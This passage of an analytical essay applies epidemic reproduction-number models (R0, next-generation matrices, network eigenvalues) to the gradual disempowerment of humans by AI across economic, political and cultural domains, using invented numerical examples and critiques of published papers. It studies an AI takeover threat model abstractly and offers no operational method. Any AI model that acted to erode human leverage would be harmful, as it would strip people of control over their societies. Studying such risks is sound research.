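# The basic reproduction number as a test for self-sustaining human disempowerment

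## What does a reproduction number say about losses of human leverage?

The basic reproduction number (R0) is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else can still catch the disease. Epidemiologists use it as a threshold test, since an outbreak can grow if R0 is above one and dies away if it is below one. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, gives values from close to 1 for seasonal influenza to between 12 and 18 for measles.

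A reproduction number can describe anything that produces more of itself and also wears off, which may include human disempowerment. Suppose people lose some of their influence over an economy or a government, and this makes the next loss harder to prevent. The reproduction number is then the average number of further losses that each loss causes before somebody undoes it. If it is above one, the decline would continue even if its original cause went away, whereas a decline with a number below one needs a continuing push from outside. Nobody appears to have published such a number for a whole society.

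### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden AI takeover. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. The authors give this dependence more weight than visible means of control such as voting, strikes and boycotts. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and the workers then spend the money, so production follows what people want. In the United States, labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Customs and ideas need people to carry them and pass them on, and a culture that ruins those people tends to disappear with them.

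AI that does people's work better or more cheaply removes the need for their labour. The usual comparison is with rentier states, which get more of their income from oil than from their citizens' labour and can therefore ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues make this comparison, and so does *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI. *Position* predicts that governments that tax AI capital instead of workers will lose their incentive to look after citizens. The comparison is decent evidence that a government is less responsive to citizens when its money comes from elsewhere, but poor evidence of a spiral, because a state could become less responsive and then get no worse.

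Humans can also lose leverage before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment patterns in real use of language models, argues that people will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams outcompete people working without AI because they are more efficient, and their output drifts from those people's values, important work will follow human values less closely even though humans are still doing it.

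A natural objection is that the systems check one another, since states regulate markets and public opinion restrains states. Kulveit and colleagues reply with three claims.

- Influence between systems is neutral towards human values. The channels through which a healthy system corrects a sick one also carry harm the other way. The tobacco industry spent decades using its economic power on both policy and public attitudes.
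- Using one system to correct another can shift the burden onto it. If a state redistributes AI profits to people who no longer earn, it repairs their incomes. But they no longer fund the state, which weakens their hold over it, and the state now has economic leverage over them.
- General incentives push each system separately. Firms want cheaper labour, states want an edge over rival states, and individuals want the help or company that AI offers. The system that is supposed to rescue the others is under pressure of its own.

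Neutral influence and shifted burdens are ways for one loss of leverage to cause another, and the reproduction number counts losses caused in this way. General incentives are mostly an outside pressure, meaning they cause losses whether or not any earlier loss has occurred. An account based on general incentives alone could therefore predict a great deal of disempowerment with a reproduction number of zero.

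The distinction also bears on a criticism of the thesis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI. If progress stalled, some of the outside pressure would ease, and what happened next to human influence would depend on whether past losses were still causing new ones.

### Leverage, loss and repair

Leverage is people's ability to change what an economy, a state or a culture does because it depends on their work, consent or attention. Someone who lives comfortably on a state payment has an income, but she has no leverage if nobody needs anything from her. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for cases where people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks, and absolute disempowerment for cases where people struggle to meet basic needs. In the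 relative case, leverage can fall a long way without anyone feeling poorer.

A loss is a reduction in a stated group's leverage below a stated baseline. Labour's 60% share of GDP could be the baseline for one part of economic leverage, and a fall to 45% would be a loss of a quarter. Labour's share is a crude proxy because it measures what workers receive, not what they could stop by refusing to work.

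The reproduction number depends on whose leverage is counted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores effective human agency from 0 to 1 but leaves open how influence is distributed among people. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the existing debate is often about power passing to a small group of humans, and they add the possibility that it passes to AI systems at everyone's expense. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the small-group version, in which the owners of AI turn economic power into political power. In that version, the total leverage of all humans may hardly change, because the owners gain what everyone else loses. But the loss to everyone else is large, and the owners' gains help drive the next one. The reproduction number could then be below one for humanity as a whole and above one for most people. It is therefore more useful to count losses to most people,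 wherever the leverage goes.

People also win leverage back, such as when a union organises a new industry or a legislature restores a right of appeal. The decay rate, δ, is the share of existing loss that people repair per year. Its inverse is the average lifetime of a loss, so at a decay rate of 0.2, losses last five years on average. The rate can also be zero, which means people repair none of the loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the word "permanent" for cases where people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

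### The model with one domain

Let x be the fraction of leverage lost in a single domain, say the economy, with 0 for the baseline and 1 for nothing left. The simplest model of contagious loss is

dx/dt = βx(1 − x) − δx

The left side is the rate at which the loss changes. On the right, β is the rate at which existing loss causes new loss while leverage is otherwise intact. The factor (1 − x) accounts for the fact that people cannot lose leverage they have already lost, and δx is the rate of repair. This is the susceptible–infected–susceptible model from epidemiology, which describes diseases that a recovered patient can catch again. *Active Control and Sustained Oscillations in actSIS Epidemic Dynamics* (2020) uses the same symbols. The model fits here because people can lose leverage again after winning it back.

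One unit of loss causes β units of further loss per year and lasts 1/δ years, so over its lifetime it causes

R0 = β/δ

A loss of leverage that spreads slowly but that nobody repairs can have a higher R0 than one that spreads quickly but lasts only a month. Brouwer makes the same argument about infections, on a scale of days rather than years.

The process is at equilibrium when dx/dt = 0. This happens when x = 0, the intact state, or when β(1 − x) = δ, which gives x = 1 − 1/R0. When R0 is below one, the second value is negative, so the intact state is the only equilibrium. When R0 is above one, both equilibria exist, and Pereira (2025), in *Epidemics models in Networks*, works out which is stable. Near x = 0, a small loss grows at the rate β − δ, so the intact state is unstable. Near x = 1 − 1/R0, a small deviation shrinks at the same rate, so that equilibrium is stable. Mei, Mohagheghi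 and colleagues (2017), in *On the Dynamics of Deterministic Epidemic Propagation over Networks*, give the full solution and state that every starting level above zero leads to x = 1 − 1/R0.

Take two invented societies that repair losses equally fast.

| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, β (per year) | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Decay rate, δ (per year) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| R0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Early change in a small loss | −4% a year | +5% a year |
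| Lasting level of loss | 0 | 0.2 |

If a shock removes a tenth of people's leverage in Society A, the formula of Mei and colleagues implies that they regain half of what they lost in about 13 years. This would take three and a half years if losses caused no further losses, so the feedback slows recovery even in this society. In Society B, an initial loss of 1% grows to 10% in about 59 years and eventually levels off at 20%.

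So in Society B disempowerment sustains itself, but people still keep four-fifths of their leverage. A lasting loss of half requires an R0 of 2, and a loss of nine-tenths requires an R0 of 10. An R0 above one is therefore not enough to show that human influence will end.

Loss can also become total when there is no repair. In the version of the model without recovery, which Mei and colleagues also treat, there is no threshold, and any spread, however slow, ends at x = 1. Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms that affect both the spread rate β and the recovery rate δ. Companies that turn profits into lobbying raise β, and a state whose AI systems can predict and shut down protest lowers δ. If the prediction of an effectively irreversible loss is right, the reason may be a fall in δ.

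R0 has no unit of time, so the same R0 can describe fast or slow growth. A small loss initially grows at a rate of δ(R0 − 1). If R0 is 1.25, the loss doubles in about 14 years when losses last five years, and in about 14 months when they last five months.

### Basic and effective reproduction numbers

The effective reproduction number is the same count made at the present state, where some leverage is already gone. In this model it equals R0(1 − x). At Society B's lasting level it is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and that is why the loss stops there, each unit exactly replacing itself. (Pereira attaches the name "effective reproduction number" to a different quantity, which adjusts for the structure of contacts in a population.)

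Confusing the effective number with R0 leads to wrong conclusions. If a crisis in Society B takes away 40% of people's leverage, the effective number drops to 0.75 and people begin to regain leverage. An observer who measured only the effective number might call the society safe. But the recovery stops with 20% of leverage still lost, because R0 remains 1.25.

The factor (1 − x) is also the part of the model that fits leverage least well. It slows the spread of losses as they accumulate, just as an epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect. But people who have lost their bargaining power at work may find it harder to defend their vote, in which case the effective number would rise as losses mount. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) has an equation with this property for machines that help produce more machines. Its "production-feedback number" divides a production rate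 by a retirement rate, much as R0 divides β by δ, and multiplies the result by a factor that can grow with the number of machines already built. A large stock of machines can then sustain itself even if a small one would dwindle. The equivalent for leverage is a state of high loss that persists even though R0 is below one.

### Loop gain

The same threshold appears if one follows a single loss through its generations. One unit of loss causes R units, which cause R² units, and so on, so the total is

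1 + R + R² + R³ + ...

If T is the total, everything after the first term is R times the whole sum, so T = 1 + RT and T = 1/(1 − R). This holds only when R is below one. At 0.8 the total is 5, at 0.9 it is 10 and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1.25 the sum grows without limit, passing 33 after ten terms and 342 after twenty. In a real society, the shrinking stock of leverage would eventually stop this growth, as (1 − x) does in the model.

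Engineers call R the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance. If R is below 1, the total effect is 1/(1 − R) times the original disturbance. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) uses the same formula for the mean size of outbreaks that cannot sustain themselves. The mean is about 1.1 cases when R0 is 0.1, and 10 when it is 0.9. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* describes "stuttering chains" of infection, such as those of monkeypox and Nipah virus, which start from an outside source and always die out. Similarly, in a society with an R0 of 0.9, losses of human leverage cannot sustain themselves, but each loss that arrives from outside grows to ten times its original size on average.

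Arinaminpathy and McLean point out that an infection with R0 above one can still die out by chance, with probability 1/R0 raised to the number of initial cases. At an R0 of 1.25, an infection that starts with one case dies out 80% of the time, and one that starts with ten dies out about 11% of the time. This applies to human leverage only where losses happen as separate events, such as one agency replacing its staff, and not where leverage declines smoothly across a whole economy.

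Most loops of interest have several links. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyses one in AI research, where better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up work on algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, which measure the percentage response to a 1% change at each link. If 1% better algorithms raised capability by 0.8%, and 1% more capability sped up research by 0.5%, the loop's strength would be 0.4 (both figures are invented). The paper adds the direct effect of existing algorithms on further progress and compares the sum with one. Crossing that threshold makes progress accelerate, whereas a loss with R0 above one merely grows. The links in a loop of lost leverage can still be multiplied in the same way. Suppose lost jobs weaken workers' political voice, which lets labour law decay, which leads to more job losses. If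 any one of those links is close to zero, the gain of the whole loop is too.

### Two kinds of loss at once

When there is more than one kind of loss, the number of further losses that one loss causes depends on which kind comes first. Brouwer's example is a disease that spreads among adults and children. Each column of the table lists the new infections caused by one infected person.

| | From one adult | From one child |
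|---|---|---|
| New adult infections | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| New child infections | 0.14 | 1.72 |

An adult causes 1.72 infections in total and a child causes 2.56, but the reproduction number is 2. One adult and one child infect 2.42 adults and 1.86 children, so the next generation is 2.14 times as large. The generation after that is larger by a factor of about 2.09, and the factor keeps approaching 2. It is exactly 2 when there are two adults for every child, because two adults and one child infect four adults and two children, which doubles the size and keeps the mix the same.

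If the table scales a mix without changing its proportions, that mix is an eigenvector and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. A two-by-two table normally has two eigenvalues, which in this case are the solutions of λ² − 3.3λ + 2.6 = 0. The 3.3 is the sum of the diagonal entries (1.58 + 1.72), and the 2.6 is their product minus the product of the other two entries. The solutions are 2 and 1.3. The eigenvalue of 1.3 belongs to a mix of three adults and minus one child, so no outbreak could consist of that mix alone. It describes how a starting group departs from the two-to-one mix. This departure grows by a factor of only 1.3 per generation while the two-to-one mix doubles, so it soon becomes negligible by comparison.

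The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the table's eigenvalues, which is 2 here. For a table with no negative entries, the spectral radius is the long-run growth factor per generation. It serves as R0, so an outbreak grows if it is above one and fades if it is below one. If economic, political and cultural leverage replace adults and children, the table becomes what epidemiologists call a next-generation matrix.

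Another of Brouwer's tables shows why adding up a column can mislead. Relabelled for leverage, it has one unit of political loss causing 0.8 units of further political loss and 0.4 of economic loss, or 1.2 in all. One unit of economic loss causes 0.7 units of further economic loss and no political loss. The eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.7, both below 1, so the losses fade even though each unit of political loss causes more than one unit of further loss. They fade because the economic loss causes no new political loss. If the 0.4 were 40, the eigenvalues would be the same. One unit of political loss would then do enormous economic harm, but that harm would still fade.

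Losses can grow through an exchange between two domains only if each domain affects the other. Kulveit and colleagues list influences in both directions between each pair of their three systems. For instance, the economy influences the state through lobbying and campaign donations, and the state shapes the economy through property law and regulation. Given their list, a zero in the real table is unlikely, but they don't say how strong any of the influences are.

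## How are economic, political and cultural losses combined into one number?

A loss in one domain can cause further loss in that domain and in the other two, so three domains have nine couplings. The next-generation matrix, K, lists them in the same layout as the table for adults and children. Each column shows how much further loss one unit of loss in a domain causes in each of the three domains before people repair it.

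Kulveit and colleagues list influences between pairs of systems, and these fill six of the entries. Other parts of their paper suggest candidates for the remaining three, which are on the diagonal.

| Further loss in | From economic loss | From political loss | From cultural loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace | Governments change property rights, taxes and the contracts that courts will enforce | Consumer tastes and attitudes to work shift, or a stigma on an industry fades |
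| Politics | Companies lobby, and donate to campaigns | A state that can predict protest finds it cheaper to withdraw more rights | Misinformation and polarising stories change how people vote |
| Culture | Companies buy media outlets and sponsor work that suits them | Governments decide what schools teach and which expression is legal | People with an interest in AI companions work to remove the stigma |

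Kulveit and colleagues call the economic entry on the diagonal a self-reinforcing cycle. They don't describe the political and cultural entries that way, so those two are an interpretation of their argument.

Evidence that one system influences another is not enough to show that human losses in one cause losses in the other. Companies already lobby governments, for example, but K has to record how much more political leverage people lose for each unit of economic leverage they lose. That entry could be positive or negative if, as Kulveit and colleagues hold, influence between systems is neutral towards human values. It would be negative if workers who lose their jobs organise and gain political leverage, as they may. Negative entries need a different calculation, so for now K has only entries of zero or above.

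### From yearly rates to lifetime couplings

The matrix comes from Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*. They defined R0 for populations in which some people infect more than others, as the dominant eigenvalue of a positive linear operator. For a finite number of groups, that operator is a matrix like K. In *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission*, van den Driessche and Watmough (2002) gave a precise definition for models built from ordinary differential equations, the kind used here.

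With several domains, the model of contagious loss becomes

dxᵢ/dt = (1 − xᵢ) Σⱼ βᵢⱼxⱼ − δᵢxᵢ

Here βᵢⱼ is the yearly rate at which loss in domain j causes loss in domain i, and the sum adds up the contributions from all three domains. Each domain i now has its own loss xᵢ and decay rate δᵢ.

The method starts by linearising this equation at intact leverage. When losses are small, 1 − xᵢ is close to 1, so one can drop it. What remains is proportional to the losses themselves, and one can write it as

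dx/dt = (F − V)x

F contains the rates at which existing loss causes new loss, so its entries are the βs. V contains everything else that happens to a loss once it exists. In this model people only repair it, so V has the decay rates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The next-generation matrix is then

K = FV⁻¹

Inverting V turns its rates into durations. As van den Driessche and Watmough explain in a passage that Brouwer quotes, the entries of the inverse are the average times an infected individual spends in each infected state. Multiplying a yearly rate of causing loss by a number of years gives an amount of loss, as β/δ did for one domain. In this model, each entry of K is βᵢⱼ/δⱼ, where δⱼ is the decay rate of the domain in which the loss started. If people are slow to repair cultural losses, every entry in the cultural column is larger.

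V can also describe losses that change form. Suppose a ministry hands its benefit decisions to an AI system but keeps its caseworkers on the payroll. While they remain, the loss is provisional, meaning that the ministry can easily reverse it. Suppose also that a provisional loss causes no further losses. The loss becomes entrenched when the caseworkers leave. Brouwer works through the same structure for a disease with a latent period, in which an infected person cannot yet infect anyone. R0 is the value for an infectious person multiplied by the share of latent cases that become infectious. If arrangements like the ministry's become entrenched at a rate of 0.3 a year and governments reverse them at a rate of 0.1 a year, three-quarters become entrenched, and R0 is three-quarters of what it would be if every loss were entrenched immediately. The step from provisional to entrenched belongs in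 V, because putting it in F would count the same loss twice.

The last step is to take the spectral radius of K, which is R0.

### Conditions for the threshold

Van den Driessche and Watmough prove that the disease-free state is stable against small disturbances if R0 is below one and unstable if it is above one. Their proof applies to leverage only if the rates vary smoothly with the level of loss and four other conditions hold.

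- Loss in one domain never reduces loss in another.
- A domain with no loss has nothing to repair.
- If leverage is intact everywhere, no loss appears.
- If losses stopped causing further losses, the existing ones would heal.

The requirement that no loss appears by itself does not hold in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, where AI labour keeps getting cheaper regardless of what has happened before. R0 therefore describes how losses would behave without such outside pressure. The theorem also applies only to small losses, so K omits any coupling that appears only after large ones, such as when a party wins enough seats to rewrite the constitution.

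Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) is one of the few papers with equations for disempowerment, but it does not meet the requirement that losses heal. Sahoo argues that AI systems which rank issues by the attention they attract will pull governments towards visible crises, and that people will gradually lose the capacity to govern in any other way. According to the abstract, a simulation shows this happening in economic, political and cultural systems at once. But the equations model only one quantity, human decision-making capacity. Each year it shrinks by up to 8% because officials delegate decisions to AI, and by another 9% if that capacity goes unused. The equations have no separate variables for the economy, state or culture, so they cannot represent how losses in one affect the others.

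They also have no term for repair, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. The average lifetime of a loss is then infinite, V has no inverse, and R0 doesn't exist. Sahoo reports a point of no return after 15 to 20 years in the baseline case and after 8 to 50 years across the range of assumptions. The endpoint is always the same, which Sahoo counts as a sign of robustness, but an equation without repair could hardly have produced a different one. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full set of institutional reforms, but the published equation cannot produce a recovery.

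The paper's historical evidence is US federal spending on prevention, which Sahoo says fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered. Sahoo also says the 2007 amount was about 86% of all federal spending, but the government spent well over $2 trillion that year, so the two figures cannot both be right. Sahoo has therefore not yet shown that lost capacity never comes back.

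If every entry of K is zero or positive, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value is a real number, zero or above, and has an eigenvector without negative entries. Without this guarantee, the supposed growth factor could be negative or complex, and the corresponding mix of losses could include a negative amount for some domain. Brouwer adds that there is only one such mix if K is irreducible, meaning that every type of infection can lead to every other type, possibly through intermediate ones.

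### An invented example with three domains

The couplings in this example are invented. Each domain has a self-coupling of 0.4. Economic loss also causes political loss, political loss causes cultural loss, and cultural loss causes economic loss, each with a coupling of 0.7.

| Further loss in | From one unit of economic loss | From one unit of political loss | From one unit of cultural loss |
|---|---|---|---|
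| Economy | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Politics | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Culture | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With a decay rate of 0.2 in every domain, the yearly rates in F are 0.08 for the self-couplings and 0.14 for the others.

Suppose there is one unit of loss in each domain. Every row of the table adds up to 1.1, so the next generation has 1.1 units in each domain. All three losses grow by the same factor, none of them is negative, and the matrix is irreducible, so that factor is the spectral radius and R0 is 1.10.

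The reproduction number is only 0.4 for each domain alone and for each pair of domains. With the economy and politics alone, for instance, economic loss causes political loss, but political loss does not cause economic loss in return. Three research teams could each study two of the domains, measure every coupling correctly and conclude that losses fade quickly, even though the society as a whole is above the threshold.

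The generations that follow from one unit of economic loss look like this, with rounded figures.

| Generation | Economic | Political | Cultural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 1.46 |

The economic column falls to 0.16 before the loss returns through politics and culture. The differential equations show the same pattern, which is worth checking because generations overlap in time and Brouwer warns against substituting the matrix for the equations. A small economic loss shrinks to about 43% of its original size in 12 years, then starts to grow, and passes its original size after about 55 years. Total loss grows by 2% a year throughout, but someone who watched only the economy would see a steady recovery for over a decade.

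The growth eventually stops. Putting the factor (1 − xᵢ) back into the equations gives a lasting loss of about 9% in each domain.

The example can also be used to check the argument of Kulveit and colleagues about shifted burdens. Suppose the government redistributes AI profits, and people recover some economic leverage because they have money to spend. Economic losses now last four years instead of five, which by itself would lower R0 from 1.10 to 1.02. But suppose also that citizens who live on state payments are easier to ignore, so that economic loss causes political loss 50% faster, at 0.21 a year instead of 0.14. R0 then rises to 1.12, so the policy leaves the society slightly further above the threshold even though it shortens economic losses. If the side effect were small enough, the policy would lower R0, so the argument depends on the size of that effect, which Kulveit and colleagues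 don't estimate.

### The gain round the circuit

One can also follow a single loss all the way round. One unit of economic loss first causes more economic loss through the self-coupling, and by the formula for loop gain this adds up to 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67 units. Each of those causes 0.7 units of political loss, which makes 1.17. The same thing happens in politics and again in culture, so the economic loss that finally comes back from culture is

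(0.7/0.6)³ = 1.59

So the same society has an R0 of 1.10 and a circuit gain of 1.59. The two numbers differ because R0 measures growth per generation, while the circuit gain measures growth over a full trip round the circuit, which takes at least three generations. Demographers also first used R0 to measure growth per generation. Coste traces the idea to a 1925 paper by Dublin and Lotka, who described it as the ratio of total births in two successive generations.

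R0 and the circuit gain still cross one at the same point. If the couplings between domains all equal c and the self-couplings stay at 0.4, R0 is 0.4 + c and the circuit gain is (c/0.6)³, so both equal one when c is 0.6.

| Coupling between domains | R0 | Circuit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.10 | 1.59 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 2.37 |

This also works when the couplings are unequal. If each self-coupling is 0.4, R0 is 0.4 plus the cube root of the product of the other three couplings, so doubling one of those three and halving another leaves R0 unchanged.

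Li and colleagues (2011), in *The Failure of R0*, regard this kind of averaging as a defect. In one of their examples, a person infects two ticks, each tick infects four farm animals, and each animal infects three people. One person therefore leads to 24 infected people, but the next-generation method gives the cube root of 24, about 2.88. They doubt that this figure has any biological meaning. Their objection is fair if we want to know how much new economic loss one economic loss causes after passing through the other domains, because the circuit gain measures that directly. It is less fair if each domain affects several others, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, because there are then many overlapping circuits with no single gain, and K covers all of them at once.

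### New loss or slower repair?

Li and colleagues' more serious complaint is that R0 depends on how the modeller divides the rates between F and V. In the three-domain example, a self-coupling of 0.4 in the economy might mean that firms stop training juniors after automating senior jobs. One analyst could count the missing juniors as a new loss, which belongs in F. Another could count them as a failure to recover from the old loss, which belongs in V, since the firm would have rebuilt its staff by hiring them.

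The second analyst moves the 0.08 from F to V, where it reduces the yearly rate of repair from 0.20 to 0.12. After the same change in politics and culture, F contains only the rates of 0.14. Every coupling between domains becomes 0.14/0.12, or 1.17, which raises R0 from 1.10 to 1.17. An analyst could go further and treat political and cultural losses as later stages of an economic loss, so that only economic losses caused by culture count as new. R0 is then 1.59, the same as the circuit gain. All three values describe the same society, in which losses grow by 2% a year.

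Moving a term between the new-loss and repair sides of the account does not change the threshold of R0 = 1. At that threshold, there is some mix of losses for which new loss equals repair in every domain. The move changes both sides by the same amount, so they remain equal. If the sides are unequal, the move preserves their difference but changes their ratio, and R0 changes too because it behaves like the ratio.

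Li and colleagues make the point with a disease model in which they add 5 to both the rate of new infections and the rate of removal. The infection spreads exactly as before. The same change to the two invented societies of the one-domain model moves the R0 of Society A from 0.8 to 0.99 and that of Society B from 1.25 to 1.01. Both now look borderline, although neither society has changed.

They admit that their example is arbitrary. They also report van den Driessche and Watmough's view that only one way of dividing the rates is epidemiologically correct, but answer that the modeller still has to judge which one. *Advancing Mathematical Epidemiology and Chemical Reaction Network Theory via Synergies Between Them* suggests, as a rule of thumb, putting every positive term that isn't a constant into F. The rule works only after somebody has decided how to write the equations, because a modeller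 who cancels the two fives first won't have them in the equations.

This rarely causes trouble with infections, since doctors mostly agree on what a new infection is. Losses of leverage are harder to count. Every year, workers lose bargaining power in some firms and gain it in others, and an analyst could record all the losses and gains or only the net change. Recording them all adds a similar amount to both losses and gains, as Li and colleagues did, and pushes R0 towards one. So comparing R0 between two countries means little unless the analysts have divided the rates in the same way, and a country with an R0 of 0.95 may be no closer to self-sustaining disempowerment than one with an R0 of 0.8. These choices don't affect whether R0 is above or below one, provided that both versions meet the conditions of the theorem.

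### Is culture the entry point?

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that culture is "the entry point of the disempowerment spiral" because people use values they get from their culture to govern both the economy and the state. In this account, if AI systems come to produce and select most of a culture, politics goes wrong, then economic regulation does, AI spreads faster, and the culture deteriorates further. This loop runs in the opposite direction to the one in the invented example. With the same couplings, R0 would still be 1.10, because reversing every arrow swaps the rows and columns of K, which leaves its eigenvalues unchanged.

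Culture could still matter more than the other domains if its couplings were different. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each unit of cultural loss causes 1.4 units of political loss, each unit of political loss causes 0.7 units of economic loss, and each unit of economic loss causes 0.35 units of cultural loss. The product of these numbers is the same as before, so R0 is again 1.10.

The left eigenvector of K gives each domain a weight, and a loss does the most damage in the domain with the largest weight. With these weights, the weighted total of any set of losses is multiplied by R0 each generation. Here the weights are 2 for culture and 1 each for politics and the economy, which one can check against K column by column.

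- One unit of cultural loss, with a weight of 2, causes 0.4 units of cultural loss and 1.4 of political loss. Their weighted total is 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2, which is 1.1 times 2.
- One unit of political loss causes 0.4 units of political loss and 0.7 of economic loss, a weighted total of 1.1.
- One unit of economic loss causes 0.4 units of economic loss and 0.35 of cultural loss. The cultural part counts double, so the weighted total is again 1.1.

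A loss that starts in culture therefore leads to twice as much loss in the long run as an equal loss that starts in politics or the economy. Demographers call such weights reproductive values and use them to measure how much each age group in a population contributes to future generations.

The earlier eigenvectors, which describe the mix that losses settle into, are right eigenvectors. In this example, the mix is two units of economic loss and two of political loss for every unit of cultural loss. Cultural losses are only a fifth of the total, although a unit of cultural loss does more harm than a unit of either other kind. A government that sent its help to the domain with the largest visible losses would overlook culture.

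So Sahoo could be right that a cultural loss is the worst one to start with, but this would not affect the threshold, because R0 depends only on K, and K does not include where a loss begins. A loss that begins in the economy reaches culture within one generation and continues from there. If people repair a fifth of existing losses each year, starting in culture instead of the economy puts society about 35 years further along the same path, since total loss takes that long to double.

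Below the threshold, all losses die away, but the total damage depends on the domain where it starts. If the couplings between domains are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 instead of 1.4, 0.7 and 0.35, R0 is 0.9. One unit of cultural loss then leads to a total of 16 units, including the original, compared with 8.6 for a unit of political loss and 8.4 for a unit of economic loss.

In a stricter sense, a domain is an entry point if it affects the others while nothing affects it. Culture would be one if economic loss caused no cultural loss, but that would break the circuit and R0 would fall to 0.4. Sahoo's own chain leads back to culture, so one could start it at any of the three domains.

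The better argument in *Memetic Capture* is that cultural losses are less likely to be repaired. Sahoo says that people notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting, but may not notice that AI has changed what they want. People don't try to undo a loss they don't feel. In the model this means a low decay rate for cultural loss, which enlarges the whole cultural column of K and so can raise R0 above one. In the first invented example, with the couplings between domains changed to 0.5, R0 is 0.9. If cultural losses last ten years instead of five, R0 rises to about 1.2.

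But halving the decay rate in the economy or in politics would have the same effect, so the argument works only if cultural losses are unusually hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic growth could hide relative disempowerment, which is a reason to doubt this. Sahoo's evidence is that recommendation algorithms on social media radicalised politics and shifted elections within a decade of their introduction. The paper's sources for this date from 2014, too early to cover most of that decade. Even if the claim is true, it would support a strong coupling from culture to politics but would not show how long cultural losses last.

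Finding out would require a measure of cultural leverage that doesn't rely on people feeling its loss. Sahoo proposes an index built from the share of attention that goes to human-made work, the share of curation decisions under human oversight, the share of social time people spend with each other, and the diversity of what AI systems produce. But Sahoo grants that a community might knowingly choose more AI in its culture, and the index would fall in that case too.

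## When does the shape of a network make loss self-sustaining?

An economy consists of many firms, and a state consists of ministries, courts and councils. A model that treats each domain as one unit averages over these institutions, which can hide whether the reproduction number is above one. Two societies can have almost the same number of links between institutions, pass losses along each link at the same rate and repair losses equally fast, yet have reproduction numbers on opposite sides of one.

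### The largest eigenvalue

In the network version of the model, each member i has its own loss xᵢ. A member can be a person, a firm or an institution. For an institution, xᵢ is the share of their leverage over it that people have lost. The equation is

dxᵢ/dt = β(1 − xᵢ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ − δxᵢ

A is the adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for every member. Its entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if loss at member j causes loss at member i, and 0 otherwise. β is now the yearly rate at which loss spreads along a single link, and δ is the decay rate, which for now is the same for every member. *Epidemic Spread in Human Networks* (2011) uses the same equation for diseases, with xᵢ as the probability that person i is infected.

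For small losses, the factor (1 − xᵢ) drops out as before, which leaves

dx/dt = (βA − δI)x

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the losses form an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, they grow at the rate βλ − δ. The fastest growth belongs to the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, so a small loss can grow if βλ₁ is greater than δ, which is the same as

β/δ > 1/λ₁

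The next-generation method gives the same answer. Here F = βA and V = δI, so K = (β/δ)A and R0 = (β/δ)λ₁. The network's shape affects R0 only through λ₁, so one can compare two networks without knowing how fast losses spread or heal.

Wang and colleagues proposed this threshold for arbitrary networks in 2003, and Chakrabarti and colleagues simplified the equations behind it in 2008. Both groups used discrete time steps, with one fixed chance per step that an infection crosses a link and another that an infected node heals. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, extended the result to diseases with incubation periods and with temporary or lifelong immunity. In each case they multiply λ₁ by a constant and check whether the product exceeds one. Only the constant depends on the disease. They describe the product as roughly a generalised R0.

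### A ring and a hub

Suppose the 101 institutions of one society form a ring in which each affects its two neighbours. In a second society, one institution is a hub that affects the other 100, and each of those affects only the hub.

| | Ring | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 101 | 100 |
| Average links per member | 2 | 1.98 |
| Largest eigenvalue, λ₁ | 2 | 10 |
| Threshold for β/δ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R0 if β/δ is 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
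| Lasting loss if β/δ is 0.2 | None | 71% at the hub, 12.5% elsewhere |

If every member of the ring has one unit of loss, each receives one unit from each of its two neighbours, so A doubles the loss everywhere and the eigenvalue is 2. In the other network, if the hub has ten units and each of the 100 others has one, the hub receives 100 units and the others receive ten each, so A multiplies the loss everywhere by ten and the eigenvalue is 10. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié show in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that the eigenvalue for a hub with n − 1 others is √(n − 1).

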